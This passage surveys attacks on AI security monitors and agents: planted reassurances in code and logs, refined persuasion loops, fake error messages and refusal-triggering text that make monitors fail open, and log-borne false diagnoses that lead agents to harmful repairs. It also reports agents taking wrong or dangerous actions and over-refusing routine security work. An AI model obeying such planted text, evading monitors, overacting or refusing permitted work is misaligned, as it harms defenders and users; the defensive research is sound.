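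In this experiment, the reassurance was part of the question, where a model has some reason to trust it, so the results don't directly measure what an outsider's text could do. They do suggest that GPT-4o mini is unusually easy to sway, and that a better model given the same texts would have lower rates than Pandey and Bhujang reported.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) put false reassurances in code comments, which an attacker could write. Some comments, for example, said that a security team had already approved the code. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with the misleading comments, while GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 91.9%. No model showed a statistically significant change.

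More elaborate claims, with named reviewers and formal approvals, were no more effective. By contrast, false authority had a 68% success rate on GPT-4o mini. But Thornton's models had easier material, because the programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long and the flaw was in plain view, so dilution was not a factor.

Thornton also tested Cloudflare's recommended remedy of removing all comments before the model reads the code. This lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, apparently because the comments had helped it interpret the programs. Giving the models the findings of an ordinary code-checking tool worked better, and together the four models tested detected 96.9% of flaws.

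### Text that an attacker refines

Newer models resist fixed texts, but an attacker who can practise can still fool them. Alexopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on two popular review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They submitted changes that reintroduced 33 security flaws that open-source projects had already fixed.

They first tried fixed templates claiming, among other things, that an expert had written the change. Only one of 264 attempts turned a rejection into an acceptance, and the tool rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Some claims aroused suspicion. One Claude Code review included the comment that security engineers would not need to state their credentials in code comments.

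Next, a language model wrote a specific argument for each change. If the review tool rejected the change, the model read the objections and revised the argument, up to ten times. This got 32 of the 33 changes accepted, at an average cost of less than $2 a round. The tools had accepted four of the changes even without persuasive text, so those four aren't evidence that persuasion works. When Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the successful reviews, Claude Code accepted the changes 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

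In the only failure, the change brought back a command that runs any text it receives as code. CodeRabbit flagged that command every time, regardless of the description.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) automates the same process for code comments. Its attacking model reads the detector's explanation, finds the assumption the verdict depends on, and writes a comment that denies it. For example, if the detector flags code because a value might be missing, the attacking model writes that another part of the program guarantees the value is present. The detector can't check this because it doesn't have that part of the program. The attacking model can try ten styles of comment and revise each one five times.

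They tested four detectors built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models. The table compares their results with those of the other code-review studies.

| Study | Reviewer | Fixed text | Refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | No significant effect | Not tested |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Claude Code and CodeRabbit | One success in 264 attempts, not repeatable | 32 of 33 changes accepted |
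| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Four detectors on older or small models | 3% to 17% of verdicts changed | 91% to 100% of verdicts changed |

The most effective comments in *ALIBI* imitated a step-by-step security analysis, which changed 81% of verdicts, or a report from a code-checking tool, which changed 70% to 74%. Comments with invented test results changed only 46%. One detector's output included the caveat that passing tests might not cover every situation.

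Only the detector in which several copies of GPT-4o debate each possible flaw failed every time. One copy must defend the code, and the attacker's comment gave it an argument to use. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned agent also relies on one model challenging another, but it wasn't tested against planted text, so its good results don't show that debate protects against persuasion.

Telling the detectors to distrust comments substantially helped only one of the four. The other three still changed their verdicts at least 93% of the time. A separate model that removed any comment it couldn't verify against the code let fewer than 3% of the attacks through. Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't test comments rewritten to get past this filter, so it would probably miss more attacks in practice.

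Attackers need feedback to refine their text, and it is easier to get in code review than in a SOC. Anyone can copy an open-source project with its review settings and practise in private. An intruder gets no such feedback from a SOC's triage model, but if the SOC uses a commercial product, the intruder may be able to buy the same one and practise on it. None of these studies tested how well a text refined on one organisation's set-up would work on another's.

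### Why models check alarms but accept reassurance

A claim that something is safe may get less scrutiny than a claim that it is dangerous. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this on eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, some of them released in mid-2026. The models looked for flaws in short pieces of real code, using notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes were false, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The models could have refuted most of the false notes by reading the code.

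False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The largest drops were in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two recent models that Liu and Gao ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. DeepSeek's basic chat model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms.

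The models' answers suggest that this happened because they verified alarms more often than assurances. When a note reported a missing check, the model usually went to the line in question, found the check and rejected the note. When a note reported that a check was present, the model often just repeated the claim. The DeepSeek chat model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It was able to check the assurances, though. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms.

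The same habit could lead a model to miss attacks in a SOC, where a record might contain a claim that an administrator approved a file transfer or that a scan was part of a planned test. Refuting such a claim takes more work than in code review, because the model has to search other systems instead of rereading a page of code. A triage model that closes an alert because its search found nothing might also accept a false approval. This is an inference from code review, and Liu and Gao's notes came from a tool that the models had been told to use, not from a log field filled in by an outsider.

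Telling the model to be more careful did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao presented the assurances as claims that still needed verification, the DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a second set, a difference that could be due to chance. They then moved the checking into a separate call to the model and listed the refuted claims beside the confirmed ones. This raised detection from 54% to 66% on new functions with false assurances. With Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

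## Stopping the model from giving any verdict

Newer models often resist attempts to make them call an attack harmless, so it can be easier to stop them from giving any verdict. Even if a model can recognise the attack, the monitor has no verdict if the model refuses, stops partway or returns output that the next program can't read. Ordinary code then determines whether the monitor fails open, letting the item through, or fails closed, holding it back.

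MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* treats failing open as a general software weakness, in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary. Programmers can introduce this weakness without noticing. Suppose the code that reads the triage model's answer raises an alert only if the answer contains the word "malicious". A bare refusal doesn't contain that word, so the item passes. If the code instead closes an alert only when the answer contains "benign", the same refusal leaves the alert open.

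### Four ways to end without an answer

| What happens to the model | What the next program receives | The monitor fails open if the program | The monitor fails closed if the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes a fake error for a real one and stops | An unfinished analysis or a report of a technical fault | Records the job as finished with no findings | Keeps the item open and starts a new session |
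| It refuses, or a safety filter blocks its answer | A refusal, sometimes with no text at all | Reads the missing finding as a clean result | Sends the item for another check |
| Its input is too large | An error, or a verdict on a shortened version | Skips the item, or accepts a verdict on part of it | Holds the item until something has checked all of it |
| Its output breaks the required format | Text that the program can't parse | Discards the text or assumes "harmless" | Treats the text as no verdict and holds the item |

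An oversized file is most dangerous when software cuts it short without recording that it did. An error at least shows that the check failed. But if a model receives only the first half of a file and the malicious content is in the second half, it can return a well-formed "benign" verdict, and the next program has no way to detect the omission.

An attack with another aim can also break the format of a model's output. When Cloudflare put 1,000 or more reassuring comments into malicious scripts, some frontier models returned garbled text or refusals instead of the required answer. One of these models also detected more of the scripts at that volume, even though its output became less dependable.

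Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated that models detected 99% of the scripts with the highest share of comments. That is reasonable for comparing models' judgement, but a working monitor has to handle every answer. If one answer in ten were malformed and the monitor let those scripts through, a detection rate of 99% would fall to 89%.

### macOS.Gaslight and its 38 false errors

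SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a malicious program for Macs that contains fake error messages intended for AI. The program can steal browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores the user's passwords, and it lets an operator run commands through the messaging service Telegram. Someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and an update to Apple's built-in malware scanner revealed it in early June. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. Apple's scanner places the sample in a malware family that SentinelLABS had already associated with North Korea.

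The program contains a 3.5 KB block of text with 38 fake system messages, averaging under 100 characters each. Some report that an access token has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that an operation keeps failing. Others warn about security flaws. The block also imitates the markers that triage software puts around a sample, so that the messages seem to come from the triage system instead of the file.

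Fake error messages in malware are a plausible attack because an agent should act on real ones, for example by stopping if its session has expired. But the agent may read real errors and text extracted from the malware in the same stream of tool output. The software that runs the agent could use ordinary code to tell whether an error is real, by checking whether the token has expired or the disk is full.

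SentinelLABS documented the messages and what they imitate. It inferred from their wording and layout that they were meant to make an AI agent abort, shorten or refuse its analysis. The researchers examined the file without running it and reported no test of the messages on any model, so the messages' success rate is unknown. None of the static scanning engines on VirusTotal detected the sample when SentinelLABS wrote its report, but this isn't evidence that the messages work, because such engines don't follow instructions in text.

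Some later accounts do not make this distinction. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the malware makes triage agents misinterpret or abort their analysis, and that this enables data theft.

In the log experiments described earlier, fake structure corrupted 96% of GPT-4o mini's summaries. But those texts supplied a finished verdict, whereas Gaslight's texts report a breakdown. A stronger model might also list the 38 error messages among its findings as suspicious.

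### Malicious packages that provoke a refusal

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that spreads through packages of ready-made code that programmers download from public repositories. Many development teams now ask a language model to check a suspicious package before they install it. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a Shai-Hulud sample designed to stop that check.

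The package kept genuine library code as cover and ran a hidden program as soon as anyone installed it. The file with the hidden program opened with several lines of plain English that seemed to concern classified documents about weapon systems. Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, concluded that whoever wrote these lines wanted the model to refuse to analyse the whole file. The lines contained no request for a favourable verdict.

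Such a refusal may come from a guardrail, a separate safeguard around the model that can cut off an answer and replace it with a refusal. Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, in the chatbot, the API (the connection other programs use) and Claude Code. Gemini analysed the file in its chatbot, but its API blocked the answer. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on local hardware all read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden program.

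In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced their answers, so a more capable model would not necessarily have helped. A team that tested the file in the Gemini chatbot would have seen a good analysis but learned nothing about how its automated pipeline, which would use the API, would handle the file. Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust their guardrails.

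On 8 June 2026, the security company Socket found similar text in Hades, another wave of the campaign. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists 37 infected files across 19 Python packages in that wave. StepSecurity, another security company, read the text as an instruction to report the package as clean. Socket's researchers, quoted by SC Media, found that it asked the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons, and thought its author probably wanted the model to refuse. The text could have had both aims, because a monitor that fails open lets the package through whether the model reports it as clean or refuses to answer.

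Socket's researchers also stressed that older detection methods still work on these packages. Cohen's sample supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and have no reason to run code during installation. A simple rule can flag a type-definition package that does, without reading the text.

### A test string that became an off switch

For a time, attackers could use an even simpler method, a string that Anthropic had published to make Claude refuse so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone who could get the string into the model's input could stop Claude from answering. According to SentinelLABS, leaked Shai-Hulud code contained such a string, meant to keep Claude Code from analysing it. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes a scheduled AI agent whose session ended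 whenever it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where someone had pasted the string. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed Claude's behaviour so that the string no longer has this effect.

If the software kept the string in the conversation and sent it again with each new request, every later request also failed until someone removed the string or started a new conversation. Other texts that trigger a guardrail could have the same effect, because the guardrail checks the entire input at once. In a monitor that handles many alerts in one conversation, one poisoned record could then stop the model from giving a verdict on the rest.

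*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed a related weakness in systems that search a store of documents before answering. A single planted document made such a system refuse a particular question. But an outsider who writes to a log seldom knows what an analyst will ask, and the paper did not establish whether one document could block a whole class of questions. Text that trips a guardrail doesn't depend on the question, though a search still has to pick the record that contains it.

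### How easily models refuse security work

Text that looks forbidden doesn't always make a model refuse. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) describes seven tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given JavaScript programs containing misleading comments, legal threats or phrases about weapons. In all seven, the model identified this material as unused code or prompt injection and carried on.

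Functions that worked like real malware had a much stronger effect. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused them in all three runs. The wording of the request also affected refusals. Opus never refused a harmless program in five runs with the usual request, but refused it in all five when the request presented the job as security work.

These samples are tiny. A program counted the refusals by searching for words such as "malware" and "compromised", which a useful warning might also contain, but a manual check of ten runs agreed with the count. The weapons text in Cohen's sample may have succeeded where these phrases failed because of its wording, the version of Claude or the guardrail in front of the model, but neither test distinguishes between these explanations.

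A larger study suggests that attackers sometimes need no special text, because security work already resembles what models learn to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague answers that avoided the details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024.

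The models most often refused requests for malware analysis (34.3%) and system hardening (43.8%), which means closing off weaknesses in a computer's settings. They refused no requests for log analysis. A monitor that only summarises logs may therefore rarely refuse by accident, but one that also analyses suspicious files could do so often.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender, against 11.6% of the others. Students may have added such statements mainly to difficult requests, which would explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals. The models may have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks.

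This could be a problem for automated triage, where the operator's instructions often tell the model at the start that it is an authorised security analyst. Campbell and colleagues studied people typing single requests, not triage agents. An agent may just move on to the next alert after a refusal, whereas a person can rephrase the request.

### Context bombs

Defenders can use refusals too. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts, hidden in decoys, that make an attacker's AI agent stop. Tracebit sells decoys for cloud accounts, such as fake passwords. Reading a decoy sets off an alert, but the attacker may act faster than the defender can respond. In the company's earlier tests, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, about eight minutes after the first alert (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*).

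For the new experiment, Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate weaknesses, each opening a path for an attack. AI agents started with low-privileged access and instructions to explore everything, cause as much impact as they could without destroying anything, and avoid notice. In some runs, but not others, the cloud account also held one decoy secret with a context bomb as its value, which the agents didn't know about in advance.

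The experiment consisted of 152 runs with five models. Three were Chinese (Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek 4 Pro), and the other two were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Result, averaged over the five models | Clean account | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
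| Agent completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without a bomb and in none with one. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed at least one attack path still fell from 80% to 22%. Text about sensitive biological topics worked best on Opus and Gemini. The three Chinese models, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers, stopped more often for Chinese text about politically sensitive subjects.

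The effect is too large to be chance, but the zero success rate for Opus is less certain than it looks. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and a true success rate as high as 18% would still produce no successes in 15 runs about one time in 20. The clean accounts also had no decoy. Testing a decoy with an ordinary password would have shown how much of the effect came from the text. Tracebit's earlier agents kept attacking after they touched ordinary decoys, so the text probably accounts for most of the effect.

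Attackers will also adapt. They could use models with the guardrails removed, which Tracebit hasn't tested, or use a simple program to filter out sensitive text before the agent reads it.

### The same text in the defender's logs

An attacker can use a context bomb against a SOC's triage model, and several details of Tracebit's work suggest that this would be easier than using one to stop an attacking agent.

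Tracebit first screened its texts on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated account and kept the ones that made the agents stop, so the texts also work on agents that are doing nothing wrong. An attacking agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens before it reaches the decoy, and Tracebit found that most texts that cause a refusal on their own fail under those conditions. A triage model that reads one short alert has much less other text in its context, so texts too weak for Tracebit's purpose might be enough to stop it.

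An exemption from the model's vendor may not solve the problem. Tracebit had an exemption from Anthropic that allowed it to use Opus for simulated attacks, yet text about biology still stopped the model. If a SOC had a similar exemption for malware analysis, its model could process the malware but still refuse because of a paragraph about a biological virus.

An attacker can also reuse existing text, because Tracebit has published its context bombs. It made them short enough to fit in a database column or a DNS record, so some may also fit in a browser identifier. According to Tracebit, most still work in base64, a common encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A filter that looks only for sensitive words would miss them in that form.

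Tracebit advises organisations using context bombs to choose texts aimed at models they don't use themselves, and to put them where a legitimate agent is unlikely to look. This reduces accidents but may not rule them out, because when a decoy raises an alert, a SOC's own agent may open the decoy to find out what the intruder saw. The advice also doesn't protect against texts that an attacker chooses, and an attacker who doesn't know which model the SOC uses could put several topics into one field.

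### Fail open or fail closed

Suppose a triage model reads 5,000 alerts a day, of which 5 are about real attacks. It passes 100 to analysts, who have time for 200. It gives no verdict on another 50, or 1%, for ordinary technical reasons.

If the monitor fails open, it closes those 50 alerts unread. If the failures are random, the team misses one real attack about every 20 days (5 × 1% = 0.05 a day), which may seem tolerable beside the model's other mistakes. But an intruder who can reliably cause a refusal raises the chance that their own alert is closed unread from 1% to nearly 100%. They need only one record to do this, and analysts see nothing unusual in their queue.

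If the monitor fails closed, the analysts receive 150 alerts on a normal day and can read them all. The intruder can respond by adding the same text to the real attack and to 2,000 harmless requests that trigger alerts. The triage model might otherwise have closed most of these decoys, but the text stops it from closing any. The queue grows to about 2,150 alerts, and if the analysts read 200 at random, they have about a 9% chance of reading the real one. With 10,000 decoys, the chance is 2%.

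The intruder needs far fewer decoys if the model handles alerts in batches. With 50 alerts per batch, 40 poisoned records, one in each of 40 batches, would leave 2,000 alerts without a verdict. The monitor can limit the damage by rerunning the failed batches one alert at a time. Only the 40 poisoned alerts would then remain unresolved, but the reruns would take 2,000 extra calls to the model.

Cohen and Zscaler both advise never counting a refusal as a pass. This is clearly right for a single file, but it doesn't solve the problem of who will review the next 2,000 refused files. Failing closed is still the better default for alert triage because it makes the attack visible, while a monitor that fails open shows nothing unusual. Frichette recommends an alert for a sudden rise in refusals, which is itself a warning sign.

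The harm from holding an item back also depends on the item. A new software package can usually wait, and Zscaler recommends a waiting period for new releases anyway. An alert describes something that has already happened, so keeping it open only takes up attention. But when the monitor checks live customer requests, failing closed can let a few lines of hostile text cause an outage.

A second check that cannot refuse avoids some of this. Cohen suggests sending unread files to static analysis, a person, or a sandbox, which is an isolated computer that runs the file and records what it does. For log alerts, fixed rules could provide part of this second check. They would miss some attacks that a language model would have caught, and an attacker who knows the rules could trigger a refusal to make the monitor rely on them.

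## When a manipulated alert sets off an automatic response

A false alarm does little damage until it leads to a response. An analyst who reads the alert first may notice that the suspicious address belongs to a customer. But some monitors can block addresses, isolate machines, reset accounts or change software without waiting for an analyst. An attacker who can influence such a monitor's verdict can make it take these actions.

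### Blocking the defender's own users

Programs that block attackers automatically are much older than language models. DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts are free tools that read a server's login records and block addresses with repeated failed logins. Cid (2007) reported in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* that an outsider could make all three block addresses they chose. The tools found addresses by matching a text pattern in the log, so an outsider could type text that the tools would treat as an attacker's address. On DenyHosts, the outsider could insert a wildcard that blocked every address, including those the administrator had told the tool never to block.

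Cid's longer article, *Log injection*, warned that any tool that parses logs could have the same weakness. Six years later, GCVE (2013), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described a similar flaw in Fail2ban. A web request containing certain text could make the affected versions block any address.

The result is a self-inflicted denial of service, in which the defender's equipment shuts out legitimate users. A stricter text pattern stops the forged addresses, but an attacker can also trigger the block with genuine events. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the limit is five, someone with a list of 2,000 usernames can lock out 2,000 employees with 10,000 login attempts, and every record of those attempts will be accurate. On a university or mobile network where many users share one public address, an attacker can get all of them blocked by triggering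 a block on that address.

With these older tools, an attacker can cause only the one action that the programmer wrote, but a language model may choose both the action and its target.

### An AI monitor that blocked its own gateway

A 2026 case study by Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for attacks in which log text makes an autonomous monitor carry out a harmful privileged action. The attacker only has to cause logged activity on a monitored machine, as almost any attack does, and needs no access to the SOC. Nguyen tested this on a working detection-and-response system in which a model read the logs and could change firewall rules without anyone checking its decisions.

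When the system had no special defences, the attacker's text hijacked it in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the system blocked the network gateway, the device that connects a network to the outside world. This is a very efficient denial of service, because one firewall rule can disrupt every machine that depends on the gateway.

The study tested one model in one installation, and its abstract doesn't name the model. Even if the eight scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 9% to 76%. The study is good evidence that an attack can work all the way from log to firewall, but it doesn't establish how often one would.

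### Agents that act too readily

An attacker may need little effort to persuade the model, because models that can take action often take too much. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In every incident, an attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to copy data out of the network. The model had 15 steps to investigate, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Some records contained text planted to provoke the wrong action.

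The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Average step of first action | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Share of the incidents it acted in that included a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

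Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and made a mistake in fewer incidents. But Sonnet 4.5 took no action in 37.5% of incidents, and when it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek or Gemini to act on a wrong target. Much of its advantage therefore came from acting less often.

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. They took about half of their actions without first looking up any trustworthy evidence about the target.

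Planted text explains only some of these mistakes. When the text was written to fit the incident, the models' actions included details from it, such as a machine's name, in 15% to 25% of cases. Crude commands to ignore instructions rarely worked. Every scenario contained planted text, so the test didn't measure how the models would behave without it. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have made the models more likely to use them. Newer versions of all four models were available by late 2026.

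Koutidis and colleagues saw similar failures when they attacked their own system, in which a model proposes responses to security incidents. The model sometimes chose an imprecise target or an action other than the intended one.

An attacker could exploit an automatic response even when the model handles hostile text well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested Gemini 4 on records of simulated attacks, with instruction-like text in every field that an attacker could write. The text did not cause Gemini 4 to close any cases, and the model rated the affected cases as malicious, which is what a SOC would want from a triage model. But if a "malicious" verdict automatically blocks the source address, an attacker could get a company's customers blocked by sending the same text from a network they also use.

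### A false diagnosis that leads to a harmful repair

If an agent can change software as well as block addresses, an attacker can use it to get in, not just to shut people out. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* on AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which keep IT systems running. When something goes wrong, such an agent reads the telemetry, looks for the cause, and proposes a repair or carries it out.

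The attacker in their experiment has no account and knows nothing about the inside of the system. A program called AIOpsDoom carries out the attack through the public website:

1. **Survey the site.** The program browses the site and lists the places that accept input. The attacker can also find out from outside which web server the site runs, and in which version.
2. **Write a diagnosis.** The program composes a short text that names a plausible cause for some errors and recommends a repair. The repair would make the system less secure.
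3. **Plant it.** The program puts the text into as many parts of its requests as it can and asks for pages, products or users that don't exist. The application logs the text along with the errors.
4. **Trigger an alert.** The requests cause a burst of errors. In the main experiment, more than 100 errors within a minute started the agent.
5. **Wait for the repair.** The agent investigates the errors, finds the text next to them and adopts its explanation.

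In one run against a test social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 records. The agent, based on GPT-4o, started with performance measurements and reached the web server's log at its fifth step, where it found a sentence attributing the errors to the server's outdated support for encryption. The agent reported this as the cause and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had named. Anyone who controls such a source can run code on the machines that install from it.

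Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs.

| What varied | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a version with known flaws 93%, add the attacker's software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

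The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders could influence only one part of its telemetry, the web addresses of requests. Their encoding garbled the attacker's text, and the agent often ignored it. The online shop produced so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes never opened a poisoned record.

GPT-4.1 noticed more often than GPT-4o that the poisoned records made no sense, so a frontier model of late 2026 would probably resist better than either. But of the 20 runs in which the attack failed, the agent recognised it in only four. In nine, the text never reached the model, and in seven the agent wholly or partly ignored it.

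The attack can work without an alert. When the agent checked the system on a schedule instead, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs, even with the more resistant combination of Flash and GPT-4.1.

A run counted as a success if the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. Another model, o4-mini, judged the runs, and a manual check of 20 found no mistakes. The applications had no real fault. If they'd had one, the agent might have found it before settling on the planted diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI agents in SOCs too, because these read similar telemetry in a similar way, but they didn't test any.

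### Why a diagnosis can succeed where a command fails

Pasquini and colleagues also tried replacing the diagnosis with ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, each followed by the same kind of harmful repair. They used the set-up that had been easiest to attack (the social network, ReAct and GPT-4o) and switched off the model's external safeguards. Every attempt failed, and in more than half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures.

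Developers train models to resist planted commands to abandon their task. But an agent can accept a false diagnosis without disobeying anyone. The operator has asked why the site is producing errors and how to fix them, and the log seems to contain the answer. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is the tendency of AI systems to satisfy a goal by taking a shortcut, and here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

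Training a model to ignore instructions in its data therefore doesn't solve the problem. The model has to check whether the explanation is true. The agent in the social network example should have been able to do this, because a web server normally reports a missing page only after the encrypted connection is working, so an encryption fault was an unlikely cause. The agent could also have noticed that advice on repairing the server was out of place in an error message about an unknown user.

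Injection filters caught few of the planted diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, flagged 15%. None of the three flagged any clean text. Prompt Guard 2 did better in Liu's tests on agent data, where it caught more than half of the injections. Training a filter on false diagnoses might catch more of them, but genuine error messages also name causes and recommend upgrades, so this could easily cause more false alarms.

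### LogJack and commands disguised as procedure

Shah's LogJack test includes attacks that fall between a crude command and a false diagnosis. Most of its 32 attack texts give the agent a command to run, but many present the command as the official solution to an error, for example by citing an invented procedure number. In five trials of each text, GPT-4o always resisted one that openly claimed to override the system and always followed another that cited a made-up procedure.

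Shah tested eight models in April 2026. The table shows the results when the agent's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems. The last column comes from ten harmless logs, some of which described completed repairs.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
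| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column makes some models look safer than they were. Devstral ran the exact command in 15.6% of trials, but ran some dangerous command in more than half. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran its command, but it ran risky commands of its own in about a fifth of trials. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the hostile text probably influenced it indirectly. Opus 4.6 was no more likely to run a dangerous command on the poisoned logs than on the harmless ones, which suggests that it tends to make changes in general.

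Recognising part of an attack can also create a false sense of security. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from the planted command but still ran the rest, which changed a setting in a live system.

Six of the texts tried to make the agent run the attacker's code. They succeeded at least once on every model except the two from Anthropic.

Among commercial filters, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts, Google's caught none, and Amazon's didn't inspect this kind of data. The filters caught the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Even an explicit command can therefore get past a filter if it looks like part of an error report.

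The agents could request any command, while many commercial products allow only a few. Shah intercepted the commands instead of running them and used text patterns to decide which were dangerous, so the figures in the middle column are approximate. Permission to act also made a large difference, since almost none of the models acted on the planted command when told only to report.

### Ghostjacking and the same model under a better attack

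In Tenet's Ghostjacking demonstration, a blocked web request led an agent to redirect a company's domain. The attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code in Tenet's own set-up. Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The same model never ran a planted command in LogJack.

One likely reason for the difference is that Tenet refined its attack by trial and error, while Shah's texts were fixed in advance. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet had one AI session develop the attack against another. Each refusal revealed more about the wording that the target would accept. In the code-review experiments, too, fixed texts almost always failed and refined ones usually succeeded. But Tenet's agent also had a different task and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement.

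The attack needs an agent that can both read the firewall's log and change the domain's settings. Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible configuration, including six Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but its figures show only that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. A company can use either product without letting an AI agent act on its logs.

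The attacks on Datadog and on Sentry, an error-tracking service, didn't require a blocked request. Websites often expose the keys that visitors' browsers use to send error reports, and anyone who copies a key can send fake reports. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Sentry attack, the service's AI agent, Seer, read a fake report and presented the attacker's solution as its own finding. A coding agent then acted on that finding and ran the attacker's program.

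Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that in June 2026, an earlier version of the Sentry attack caused AI agents at more than 100 companies to run Tenet's test code. Tenet controlled the code, but a real attacker could have used the same method to run a harmful program with a developer's permissions.

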